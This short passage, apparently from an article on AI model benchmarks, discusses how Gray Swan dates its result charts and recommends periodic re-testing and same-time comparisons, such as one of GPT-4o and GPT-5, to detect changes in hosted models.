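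Gray Swan gives a measurement date with each chart, which helps readers spot old results. Repeating a small part of the test every month on models already in the table would help more. If a model's rate fell from 6% to 2% without a new release, and the rates for the open reference models did not change, the likely cause would be a change in the hosted service. To compare two particular models, it is safer to test both at the same time under one protocol, as Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-4o and GPT-5.
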